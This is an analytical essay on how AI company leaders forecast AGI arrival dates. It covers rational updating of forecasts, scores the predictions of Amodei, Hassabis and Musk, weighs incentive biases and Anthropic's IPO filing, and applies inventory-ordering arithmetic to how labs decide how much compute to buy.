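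Tom Davidson developed a general method for this kind of updating at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. The forecaster chooses a chance of success for the first trial and a number of "virtual successes", which sets how slowly that chance falls after failures. In the simplest version, with one virtual success and a first-year chance *p*, the chance of AGI in the next year after *n* years without it is

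1 ÷ (1/p + n)

If *p* is 25%, the chance of AGI in the coming year falls to 14% after three years without it and 8% after eight, and the median wait grows from 3 years to 6 and then 11. Epoch AI explains that Davidson also uses an alternative to the calendar year, in which one trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. When the field is growing quickly, each year then contains many trials. This raises the chance of AGI in the coming year, but a year without AGI also counts as many failures.

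The mathematician I. J. Good lengthened his forecast over time. In 1962 he guessed that machines would bring about an explosion in science by 1978, which was 16 years away. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. That was 24 years away, whereas his original date was by then only eight years away. The later forecast was still much too early.

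Whether the expected wait should stay the same also depends on what AGI requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between insight and "grind", meaning progress that takes a lot of work and money. If AGI depends on insight, a fairly constant hazard rate is plausible, because a crucial idea could occur to someone in any year. If it depends on grind, the wait should shrink as the work gets done, as it does when building a railway. Three years into a five-year job, about two years should be left. If the builder still says five, the original estimate was wrong or the work has gone badly.

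### Why a rational forecaster's date should slip

A probability for a fixed claim, such as "AGI by the end of 2030", is easier to check than a wait that starts again with each statement. A rational forecaster's probability for a fixed claim must not drift in a predictable direction, because a forecaster who expects to be more confident next month already has reason to be more confident today. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with no predictable drift a martingale.

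The probability can still be likely to fall. With a 25% hazard rate, the chance of AGI within three years is 58%. After one year there is a 25% chance that AGI has arrived, which makes the probability 100%. Otherwise only two years remain and the probability is 44%. The average is the same as at the start:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 44% ≈ 58%

The forecaster expects that their probability of AGI by a given date will probably fall a little, but might rise a lot. Weighted by their likelihood, these changes cancel out. As long as AGI doesn't arrive, outsiders will see only the falls, which can look like the forecaster is backing away from the prediction even though the prediction implied them.

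The expected date must move later for a similar reason. It is an average over all the years in which AGI might arrive, so when the earliest of them passes without AGI, the average of the remaining years is later. With a 25% chance each year, the average arrival is in year four, and it moves to year five if year one passes without AGI. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a 2026 post, points out that this average is undefined if AGI might never arrive, so most forecasters give a median. The median can't get earlier just because time passes, either, so a forecaster whose date stays fixed or moves earlier must have had some good news about progress.

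### A test for beliefs that move too much

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the rule against predictable drift into a statistical test. The test compares how much a person's probability moves with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the person is sure. For a rational forecaster, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. Someone who often changes their mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before.

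According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, many people's AGI timelines shortened in early 2025, after the first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, they became longer than they had been before those models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes timelines shortening again soon afterward. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

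Suppose someone's probability of AGI by the end of 2030 went from 50% to 70%, then to 40%, then back to 70%. The movement is

0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.22

but uncertainty fell by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. This looks like overreaction, but a rational person could easily have had the same record after a year of conflicting news. Augenblick and Rabin show that if a forecaster starts at 50%, one record is enough to reject rationality with 95% confidence only if its movement is more than about 2, nine times as much as in this example.

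The test works better with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using it only when the total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and is eventually settled produces movement of 0.25 on average, so reaching 3 takes about a dozen such questions. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than a rational forecaster would show. AGI is one event, and combining several leaders' probabilities wouldn't help much, because they are all reacting to the same news.

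*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) later found, in experiments and market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too much after a routine model release and too little after a result that should change them substantially.

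Leaders usually give dates instead of probabilities, which makes the test impossible. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for some rational forecaster. A move from 2028 to 2032 is large for someone who was sure AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2029, but small for someone whose range extended to 2100. Without knowing the range, one can't tell whether the forecaster moved too far.

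### Amodei's sliding date

The middle of Amodei's window slipped by two years between August 2023 and February 2026, but the first forecast was for a much less capable system. The forecasts of powerful AI from early 2025 are a fairer starting point. By February 2026, the middle of the window had slipped by about seven months from Amodei's Davos forecast, made 13 months earlier in January 2025, and by about 13 months from Anthropic's advice to the White House, made 11 months earlier in March 2025.

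With a constant hazard rate, the forecast date would slip by one year for each year that passed without powerful AI. These changes are therefore about what one would expect from an honest forecaster, but also from someone who always says "about two years". A single year isn't enough to tell which of these Amodei is.

Amodei's wording can also make his predicted date seem to move later when it hasn't. In the February interview, he said that a country of geniuses could exist in one to two years (Fortune, 2026), and he also gave his fifty-fifty hunch of one to three years. Someone who compared the "could" in one interview with the even odds in another would see a delay even if his views hadn't changed.

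Amodei didn't state a hazard rate, but his probabilities are close to those from a constant one. If there is a 50% chance of powerful AI within three years, the constant yearly rate is

1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 21%

and the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.5^(10/3) ≈ 90%, which is the figure he gave. This may be a coincidence, because he explained the remaining 10% differently. In the interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei*, he put about 5% on shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and another 5% on AI failing to master tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. This suggests a high hazard rate for a few years and a much lower one after that.

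Amodei also said that clever new methods matter much less than compute, data and a few other ingredients. If AGI mostly depends on inputs that companies can measure and plan, the predicted wait should shrink as they add more of them, so a constant wait is harder to defend. He said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there." An error of that size would hardly matter in a twenty-year forecast, but it is about as long as the wait he now predicts.

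His two probabilities do allow a check in the future. If there is no powerful AI by early 2029, his probability that it will arrive by early 2036 should fall from 90% to

(0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 80%

unless other evidence has made him more optimistic. This holds whether or not the hazard rate is constant. Saying "90% within ten years" again in 2029 would be a different claim, because the deadline would then be 2039.

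### Hassabis's approaching date

Hassabis, by contrast, moved his forecasts earlier by more than a year between June and October 2026. The passage of time can't explain this, so he must have seen evidence of faster progress, given such evidence more weight, or lowered his standard for AGI. There was plenty of such evidence in 2026. Sarma and colleagues also found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates by early that year, so his change of mind wasn't unusual.

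Many revisions in the same direction can be a sign that a forecaster is updating too slowly. Hassabis has made about four since 2025. If revisions in either direction were equally likely, four in a row would go the same way about one time in eight, so his record isn't very surprising yet. But if he expects to keep moving the date nearer, he should give the nearer date now.

Augenblick and Rabin's test wouldn't settle the matter even if Hassabis gave a probability each time. If his January 2026 estimate of a 50% chance by the end of the decade has risen to 80%, the movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty has also fallen by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The two are equal for any single change from 50%, so the test can't detect an overreaction or an underreaction until his estimate changes again.

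### Musk's "next year"

Musk's forecasts are easier to judge because their deadlines are short. In March 2024 he said that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. If "probably" meant 70%, he saw a 30% chance of being wrong. Someone who put the chance at 5% a year would have seen a 91% chance that it wouldn't happen in those 21 months. The miss therefore favors that person's forecast over Musk's by about three to one. Musk's 2020 forecast of vastly smarter AI within five years also failed, but the two periods overlap, so one can't simply multiply the odds.

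A forecaster can name next year as the most likely year for AGI every year and still be well calibrated. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already arrived, the next year is always the most likely one, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived before. This is true even if the chance is only 5% a year. But it doesn't justify Musk's 2024 forecast, because "probably" means a chance of more than 50%. If he forecast a 70% chance every year and that was correct each time, the chance of missing five in a row would be only about 0.2%.

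In January 2026 Musk said that AI smarter than any human would arrive no later than 2027. If he meant this as a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, the result will favor the forecaster who said 5% over him by about 90 to one. If he meant 90%, the ratio will be about nine to one. If such AI does arrive by then, the result will favor Musk by roughly ten to one, provided that people can agree on what counts as smarter than any human.

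## Why might leaders' forecasts be biased, and do they know something others do not?

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start AI companies, and forecasting an early date then helps them raise money. Both effects could make leaders' dates too early. But leaders also see new models months before other people do, and in 2026 some outsiders who examined that private evidence moved closer to the leaders' view. So leaders probably know more than others about the next year of AI progress. There is little sign that they know more about when AGI will arrive, since people inside the same company disagree about it.

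### Who ends up leading an AI company

The gap between company leaders and academics may partly reflect the careers they chose. In Barfield's *Startups and academics clash* (2025), Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge University programme on the future of AI, suggests that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join companies that put a lot of resources into them.

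This selection effect could produce a large bias even if everyone is honest. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people estimate when AGI will arrive, their estimates form a bell curve around 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, and 2050 is correct. If only the 100 people with the earliest dates go into AI companies, their average will be about 2032. Similarly, auction winners often pay too much because the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the value.

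The evidence for self-selection is indirect. AI Impacts found that people who made public statements about human-level AI put it roughly a decade earlier than similar people did in surveys. Legg already expected AGI around 2028 when DeepMind was about a year old, so success in the AI business can't have given him the idea. (He may still have found the date useful, since a young company needs investors.)

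The same process could make academics' forecasts too late, because people who doubt the present methods have more reason to stay at a university. Barfield reports that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Some leaders might agree, since they also expect new methods. Altman said early in 2026 that AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs.

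Self-selection explains why the two groups disagree, but not which is right. If AGI arrives in 2030, the people who joined the companies because they expected it soon will have been right.

### Money, recruits and politics

Critics charge that leaders give early dates because doing so benefits their companies. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off." In his view, leaders describe AI as so dangerous that only they can be trusted to operate it, which makes everyone else dependent on them. An early date can also attract researchers who want to work on something historic, and it gives politicians a reason to take a company's advice now.

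Critics call Anthropic's version of this "doom marketing", meaning promoting a product by warning how powerful it is. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions the charge in connection with a June 2026 post, published days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, in which the company suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development. A real slowdown would cost Anthropic a lot of money, which counts against the charge. But the proposal depended on other companies agreeing and on some means of enforcement, so Anthropic risked little by making it.

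The leaders who need the most money do not consistently give the earliest dates, as one would expect if early dates were mainly a way to raise money. Sutskever raised billions of dollars and still said five to twenty years. Hassabis gave his earliest date in October 2026, two months after he stopped running Google DeepMind, although he still leads a company that uses AI to discover drugs. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and expects superintelligence in 2027. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that many people sincerely hold short timelines.

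Incentives may affect how leaders word their forecasts more than what they believe. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027 more firmly in a blog post for the general public than in its formal advice to the White House. Redwood Research points out that the post cited Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as its source, although that essay gave 2026 only as the earliest possible date. Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 appeared in TIME eight days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, when bold claims were especially useful to the company.

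Motives other than money may also bias leaders' forecasts. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarizes the journalist Kevin Roose's account of what drives the three best-known leaders. Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction and then concluded that the United States had to build the bomb before Nazi Germany did. Someone who justifies building a dangerous technology by saying that a more reckless person will soon build it has a reason to believe that it is coming soon. If AGI were thirty years away, it would be harder to argue that a careful person must join the race now. This kind of bias doesn't require greed or dishonesty, and the person who has it may not notice. But nobody has measured whether it affects Amodei's forecasts.

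Leaders also have reasons to give later dates or keep quiet. O hEigeartaigh says talk of superhuman AI causes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. A government that believed AGI was two years away would have more reason to regulate the companies or take them over. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's securities filing. Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Still, a leader looking for investors probably gains more from an early date than a late one.

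### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the US public for the first time must file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to it. Anthropic filed one in October 2026. The State of AI, a website, argues that the filing's warnings carry more weight than earlier ones because the company made them under legal liability. US law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering.

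Anthropic's IPO filing has a 69,800-word section on risk factors, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic states that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Amodei has long said in public. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The word "could" in the filing is consistent with that range, but also with a much lower chance, such as 1%.

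The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He finds that the filing covers existential risk only briefly and mostly treats the problem of controlling AI as an ordinary one, as if Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. Both his impression and that of Nolan and Mills can be right, because they compare the filing with those of other companies, while he compares it with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere.

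One sentence seems to contradict the short timelines. "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time," the company wrote, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company about to create a country of geniuses might be expected to grow faster than ever. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. If it grew 14-fold twice more, it would reach

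16.28 × 14 × 14 ≈ $3,190 billion

in the first half of 2028 alone, or about a fifth of the US economy's output over the same six months. Growth has to slow whether or not powerful AI arrives, so the sentence says almost nothing about when Anthropic expects it.

Anthropic's warning about demand is more informative. In its filing, the company acknowledged underestimating how much compute it would need, but warned that if it now overestimated demand, it could end up paying for expensive equipment it hardly used. This warning fits Amodei's personal estimate in February, a 50% chance of powerful AI within three years, better than the company's earlier "we expect" statement, because a company that was sure of having powerful AI within months would be unlikely to worry about unused equipment.

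Other parts of the filing support the short timelines. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. This loop is also the main reason people give for expecting powerful AI soon.

However, risk factors reflect legal incentives as well as what leaders believe. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk but have little reason to sue over a listed risk that never materialized, so lawyers tend to include everything. An interviewer, by contrast, may encourage a chief executive to be bold. The filing shows that Anthropic takes both fast progress and weak demand seriously, but not which Amodei considers more likely.

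Shareholders will also have little power to punish a bad forecast. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), one special share held by the co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. Investors therefore can't vote Amodei out, though they can sell their shares or sue.

### Emails from the Musk and OpenAI lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the two sides have since released many of the founders' old emails. Emails like these might show if leaders gave early dates in public while privately expecting AGI much later, but some show the opposite.

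In July 2017, another OpenAI founder wrote to Musk that robotics should be completely solved within three years. The founder added that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be a real chance of waking up to AGI. The founder expected finding that algorithm to take another two to four years, which implied AGI between 2023 and 2025. Nine months later, OpenAI said in its Charter only that the timeline was uncertain.

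The private forecast was bolder than the public one, and it was wrong about robotics. It is also an imperfect test of sincerity. Musk was OpenAI's main donor and the email was about how to pay for building AGI, so the writer had the same incentive to give an early date as a chief executive talking to investors.

Musk was privately pessimistic about OpenAI, which he had helped to found. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year. Microsoft invested $1 billion the next year, so he could say that his condition was met. Even so, his forecast was extremely confident, and most people who gave OpenAI any chance forecast more accurately.

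These emails are from the companies' early years, and each side released the ones that helped its case. They don't show what Altman or Musk privately believes about AGI now.

### How finance chiefs misjudge uncertainty

A leader can be honest and well informed but still too certain. The best evidence on how executives judge uncertainty comes from their forecasts of stock market returns. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 such forecasts made by chief financial officers over ten years. Each executive gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but only 36% of the returns fell inside the ranges.

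According to McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*, a textbook summary of the study, the ranges were 14.5% wide on average, while the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual returns were 42.2% apart. The ranges were therefore about a third as wide as they should have been. If returns follow a bell curve, ranges that narrow will contain about 34% of them, close to the 36% the researchers found.

The study covered the 2008 financial crisis, which few people foresaw, but the executives' ranges were also too narrow in calm years. When markets were more uncertain, the executives lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and they did worst in these periods.

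Executives who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own companies. An earlier version of the paper, Ben-David, Harvey and Graham's *Managerial Overconfidence and Corporate Policies* (2007), reports that these executives' companies seemed to invest and borrow more. This correlation doesn't prove that narrow forecast ranges cause high spending, because companies inclined to spend heavily may hire overconfident executives.

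AI leaders, like finance chiefs, probably give forecast ranges that are too narrow. Finance chiefs can check a market forecast within a year and learn from the result, but nobody has been able to check a forecast of AGI. The habit isn't limited to executives. Graham, Harvey and Payne cite laboratory studies in which people gave ranges that were too narrow for quantities such as the number of eggs produced in a year, and Carlini's readers made the same mistake on questions about AI.

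But the study shows that executives' ranges are too narrow, not that their central estimates are too early. Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. If we treat that as an 80% range and triple its width around the same midpoint, it becomes one to four years. Even the later end, 2030, is 17 years before the researchers' pooled date of 2047 for machines that can do every task. Overconfidence as large as the finance chiefs' therefore explains only a small part of the gap. The range might need to be even wider, since AGI is harder to predict than the stock market, and most of the extra width would have to cover later dates because AGI can't arrive in the past.

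Unlike a finance chief, who has no influence over the stock market, an AI leader decides how many researchers and chips to put into developing AGI. This influence could make the leader's forecast more accurate, but it could also give the leader a false sense of control.

### What insiders can see

Leaders know how well unreleased models perform, whether recent experiments worked and how much compute their companies will have next year. This gave Anthropic's staff an advantage in at least one case in 2026. When the LEAP panel forecast time horizons, it started from a figure about half of what Claude Mythos Preview achieved, and Anthropic's staff had already built that model.

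METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn is a better test, because METR saw the private data and had nothing to sell. METR found that progress had sped up, and Kokotajlo's group, which had no access to the data, moved its forecast earlier as a result. If the private evidence had been unimpressive, METR could have said so. This suggests that leaders' confidence in 2026 was not just salesmanship.

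The dispute over scaling is a larger case. According to VandeHei, Altman and Amodei bet early on scaling laws, while Hassabis was deeply sceptical, and the bet gave their companies a substantial lead. Altman and Amodei were right before most of the field, but OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, so others could read the same evidence. Their advantage seems to have come from taking that evidence seriously and spending money on it, rather than keeping it secret. Hassabis also had inside knowledge, as the head of one of the world's best AI labs, and it didn't lead him to the same view.

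Sarma and colleagues note that people within one company often disagree too. In late 2025, Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic, Amodei and fellow co-founder Jack Clark, who expected powerful AI as early as the company officially forecast. However, Greenblatt thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later. If Anthropic's private data clearly pointed to early 2027, more of the people who could see it should have agreed on that date.

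The colleagues' dates were still much earlier than most researchers'. Private data could explain this, but so could self-selection, since they chose to work at Anthropic. To separate the two, researchers could ask new employees for a date before they see any private data, and again six months later. If their dates moved earlier by much more than other people's did over the same period, that would be evidence that the private data matter.

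Inside knowledge gives leaders only a short lead over the public, because a company usually releases its best models within months. It also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Amodei presumably had access to the best figures on AI-written code at Anthropic, but the company took about a year longer than he predicted to have AI write 90% of its code. Anthropic also warns in its S-1 that its progress could speed up a lot before it noticed (quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, Carpenter, 2026).

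### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives. If investors believe the forecast, they give the company money to buy chips and hire researchers, who can then run more experiments and train larger models. If a lack of compute was holding progress back, AGI arrives sooner than it would have if nobody had believed the forecast.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon could speed up progress by helping companies raise money to develop models. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. If early forecast dates helped raise that money, most of their effect on progress may be still to come.

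This makes it difficult to score the forecasts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of AGI is 20% a year if investors pay for a large effort and 10% a year if they don't. The chance of AGI within three years is then

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% with the money, and 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% without it.

A leader puts the probability of AGI at 49% and a sceptic puts it at 27%. Each forecast would be calibrated if investors believed it, but we will only ever observe the outcome of the one they do believe.

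Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how their dates would change under different levels of investment. People could then score a leader's forecast fairly by checking only the date given for the level of investment that actually occurred. Sarma and colleagues also treat capital investment as a useful signal of when AGI will arrive, because investors have their own money at risk. But if investors got their dates from company leaders, their investment partly reflects the leaders' forecasts and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

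A company's internal goals can have a similar effect. Greenblatt found it unclear whether OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher was a prediction or an ambitious goal. OpenAI's staff plan their work around such dates, so when the company announced its research intern on time, it showed that it could both carry out a plan and predict the future.

Investment can speed up only the parts of AI development that money can buy. Hassabis calls computing power the biggest bottleneck. If he is right, a forecast that attracts capital could bring AGI noticeably closer. If LeCun is right that larger language models won't lead to human-level AI, the same capital could delay it by drawing researchers away from better ideas. Musk's forecasts have not come true so far, although xAI raised and spent billions of dollars.

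A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If governments believed Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI would arrive in 2027 and agreed to slow its development, the prediction would fail. A score based only on whether the prediction came true would then count against Anthropic, even if the company had been right about what would have happened without the agreement.

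## How does a lab decide how much computing power to buy?

AI companies decide how much compute to buy mainly by forecasting their revenue a year or two ahead. A leader's AGI forecast affects how much the company buys only if the leader expects AGI to earn money, or help build better models, soon after the data centers open. Amodei expects powerful AI within a few years, but Anthropic has bought far less compute than that forecast seems to justify, because he is less sure when customers will pay for such AI. In early 2026 the company's revenue grew faster than he had planned for, and it ran short of compute. Researchers use separate forecasts, fitted to small experiments, to choose the size of each training run.

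### Ordering before demand is known

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that a company needs a year or two to build or reserve a data center. An order placed at the start of 2026 therefore supplies compute for 2027 or early 2028. The company has to promise to pay, usually for several years, before it learns how many customers it will have.

Because of this delay, a leader who expects AGI within a year can move existing chips from serving customers to training, but can't get many new ones in time. In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027. If that was right, most of the data centers it ordered in early 2026 would open too late to help create powerful AI, and would mainly be useful for running it.

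Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying much more computing power. Amodei had recently told another interviewer that the company was expanding more responsibly than its competitors. Patel found this hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argued that AI workers who could do everything a Nobel Prize winner can would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expected them soon should want the largest data center it could get.

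Amodei answered that he was confident in his forecast of the technology but much less sure of his forecast of the revenue. Trillions of dollars might arrive one or two years after the technology, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Even if AI invented a cure for every disease, he said, companies would still have to test the drugs, manufacture them and get them approved. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to deliver the polio vaccine to the most remote places.

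### What an error of one year would cost

Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion in annualized revenue, which is what it would earn in a year at its current rate. Revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring it to

10 × 10 × 10 = $1,000 billion

by the end of 2027. With fivefold growth it would be 10 × 5 × 5 = $250 billion. If tenfold growth continued but arrived a year late, it would be only $100 billion. The table shows what would happen if Anthropic had agreed to pay $1 trillion a year for compute from the end of 2027, ignoring its other costs.

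| Revenue growth | Annualized revenue, end of 2027 | After paying for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $1 trillion | $0 |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | −$200 billion |
| Fivefold in both years | $250 billion | −$750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | −$900 billion |

Amodei assumed that the company would have to commit to spending $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. He said that nothing could save it from bankruptcy even if its revenue were $800 billion a year. The arithmetic supports this, because the company would fall short by $200 billion a year, more than the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised in total by October 2026.

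He forecasts powerful AI in one to three years. That range leaves room for the one-year delay that he said would destroy the company, so he can believe his forecast and still refuse to buy computing power as if the earliest date were certain.

Patel objected that if drug companies and banks were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies, or Anthropic could use them to build better AI. This is a good reason to expect a shorter delay between the technology and the revenue, but it doesn't remove the delay. A drug company run by AI would still need patients for its trials, and AI research earns nothing until someone pays for the resulting model. Anthropic would have to keep paying for compute in the meantime.

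Amodei doubted that spending $1 trillion a year on compute would benefit Anthropic much more than spending $300 billion. Patel thought it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei also said that nobody could manufacture $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027, the amount his forecast might seem to call for.

Amodei thought the industry as a whole was already spending close to what Patel's argument implied. He estimated that companies would build data centers drawing 10 to 15 gigawatts of electricity in 2026, and that this would roughly triple each year, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. He put the cost at $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, which comes to $1–1.5 trillion a year in 2028 and $3–4.5 trillion in 2029. He worked out these rough figures as he spoke, by extending a trend rather than counting signed orders.

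### How much to buy when the forecast is uncertain

Shops face a simpler version of this problem when they order stock before a season begins. The standard rule compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *u* be the loss for each unit the buyer is short, and *o* the loss for each unit nobody uses. Another unit is worth buying as long as

*u* × (chance that demand exceeds the order) > *o* × (chance that it doesn't)

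The best order is therefore large enough to meet demand with a probability of *u* ÷ (*u* + *o*).

We can illustrate the rule with stylized numbers Amodei gave Patel, for a company whose $50 billion of inference compute supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of compute brings in three dollars, so the company loses two dollars of profit if it buys a dollar too little compute (*u* = 2) and one dollar if it buys a dollar too much (*o* = 1). It should therefore buy up to the 67th percentile of its demand forecast, which means accepting a shortage one time in three.

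How much compute a lab should buy depends on the spread of its forecast as well as the median. Suppose two forecasters both have a median of $250 billion for the compute a company will need in 2027. The more confident one gives an 80% chance that the figure will be between $130 billion and $470 billion, while the other's 80% range is $70 billion to $900 billion. The table shows how much each should buy, assuming log-normal distributions.

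| Loss from a shortage and a surplus | Percentile to buy up to | Confident forecaster | Unsure forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage costs twice as much | 67th | $310 billion | $385 billion |
| Equal | 50th | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| Surplus costs twice as much | 33rd | $200 billion | $160 billion |

Uncertainty is a reason to buy more computing power if running short is worse than having too much, and less if the reverse is true. A risk of bankruptcy makes a surplus worse, because a bankrupt company loses its future as well as the money it wasted. The table assigns the same harm to each dollar of unused computing power, but in practice the harm would jump when the company ran out of cash.

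If AI leaders, like finance chiefs, give forecast ranges that are too narrow, those who worry mainly about shortages will buy too little computing power, and those who worry mainly about bankruptcy will buy too much.

The rule also shows how someone can expect enormous revenue from AGI without ordering compute to match. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 25% chance that AGI will create a boom before the order runs out. A company buying up to the 67th percentile should then order the same amount whether the boom would require $1 trillion of compute or $10 trillion, because all the outcomes with a boom lie above that percentile. But if the chance rises above one in three, the best order jumps. The decision therefore depends on the probability that AGI produces revenue by a certain year, which for Amodei must be lower than his probability of powerful AI by the same year.

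Real companies can't easily work out *u* and *o*. Idle chips can run experiments, so a surplus dollar isn't a complete loss. But if research compute has to grow in step with inference, as in Amodei's example, each dollar of total compute brings in only $1.50. Then *u* is 0.5 instead of 2, and the best order falls from the 67th percentile to the 33rd, even without a risk of bankruptcy.

### Did Anthropic buy too little?

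Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd annualized this as 81-fold growth and thought it was probably the fastest ever for a company of Anthropic's size. Todd didn't think it could last, partly because there wasn't enough compute.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion. If its annualized revenue rose smoothly from $10 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, it earned about $4.6 billion in that quarter and $11.7 billion in the second. A constant growth rate in the second quarter would put annualized revenue at about $70 billion by the end of June. This rough estimate suggests that Anthropic was most of the way to $100 billion, the tenfold target for December, halfway through the year. It would already have passed $50 billion, the December figure under a plan for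 fivefold growth.

In a June interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the journalist Emily Chang asked Amodei about reports of overloaded servers and customers who had used up their allowance. He denied that Anthropic had bought too little compute "by any reasonable standard". He said the company had planned for tenfold growth, and that if it had planned for 80-fold growth and got tenfold, it would have had eight times too much compute.

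That is a good defense against the claim that Anthropic should have planned for 80-fold growth, but the company could have planned for something in between. In February, Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic had bought enough computing power for fairly strong growth but not for a tenfold increase. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he expected tenfold growth and deliberately bought somewhat less computing power than it would require.

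Anthropic bought too little computing power, as it acknowledged in its October filing. But one shortage in a year of exceptional growth can't show whether its plan was too cautious, because a company that follows the stocking rule in the illustration will run short a third of the time.

The shortage was also easier to fix than the one- to two-year lead time suggests. Amodei told Chang that a company with real demand could get more compute within a month or two, and mentioned deals with Google and Amazon. A company can do this when someone else has already built the data centers, though it has to pay the market price. According to Todd, the price of renting compute had risen 30% in about four months, after years of falling about 30% a year. That left it about 46% higher than if the decline had continued. If every AI company underestimates demand at once, none of them can fix the shortage by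 renting from the others.

Anthropic has since committed itself to buying much more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the total from an amended filing in November, which covers purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, payments after the first year average

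(451.6 − 70.7) ÷ 3.25 ≈ $117 billion a year

until the end of 2030. This is less than twice the estimated annualized revenue in June 2026, and far below the trillion dollars a year that Amodei had said he couldn't risk. Anthropic could probably pay it without powerful AI if its customers stayed. It would also have to buy a great deal more if powerful AI brought in trillions.

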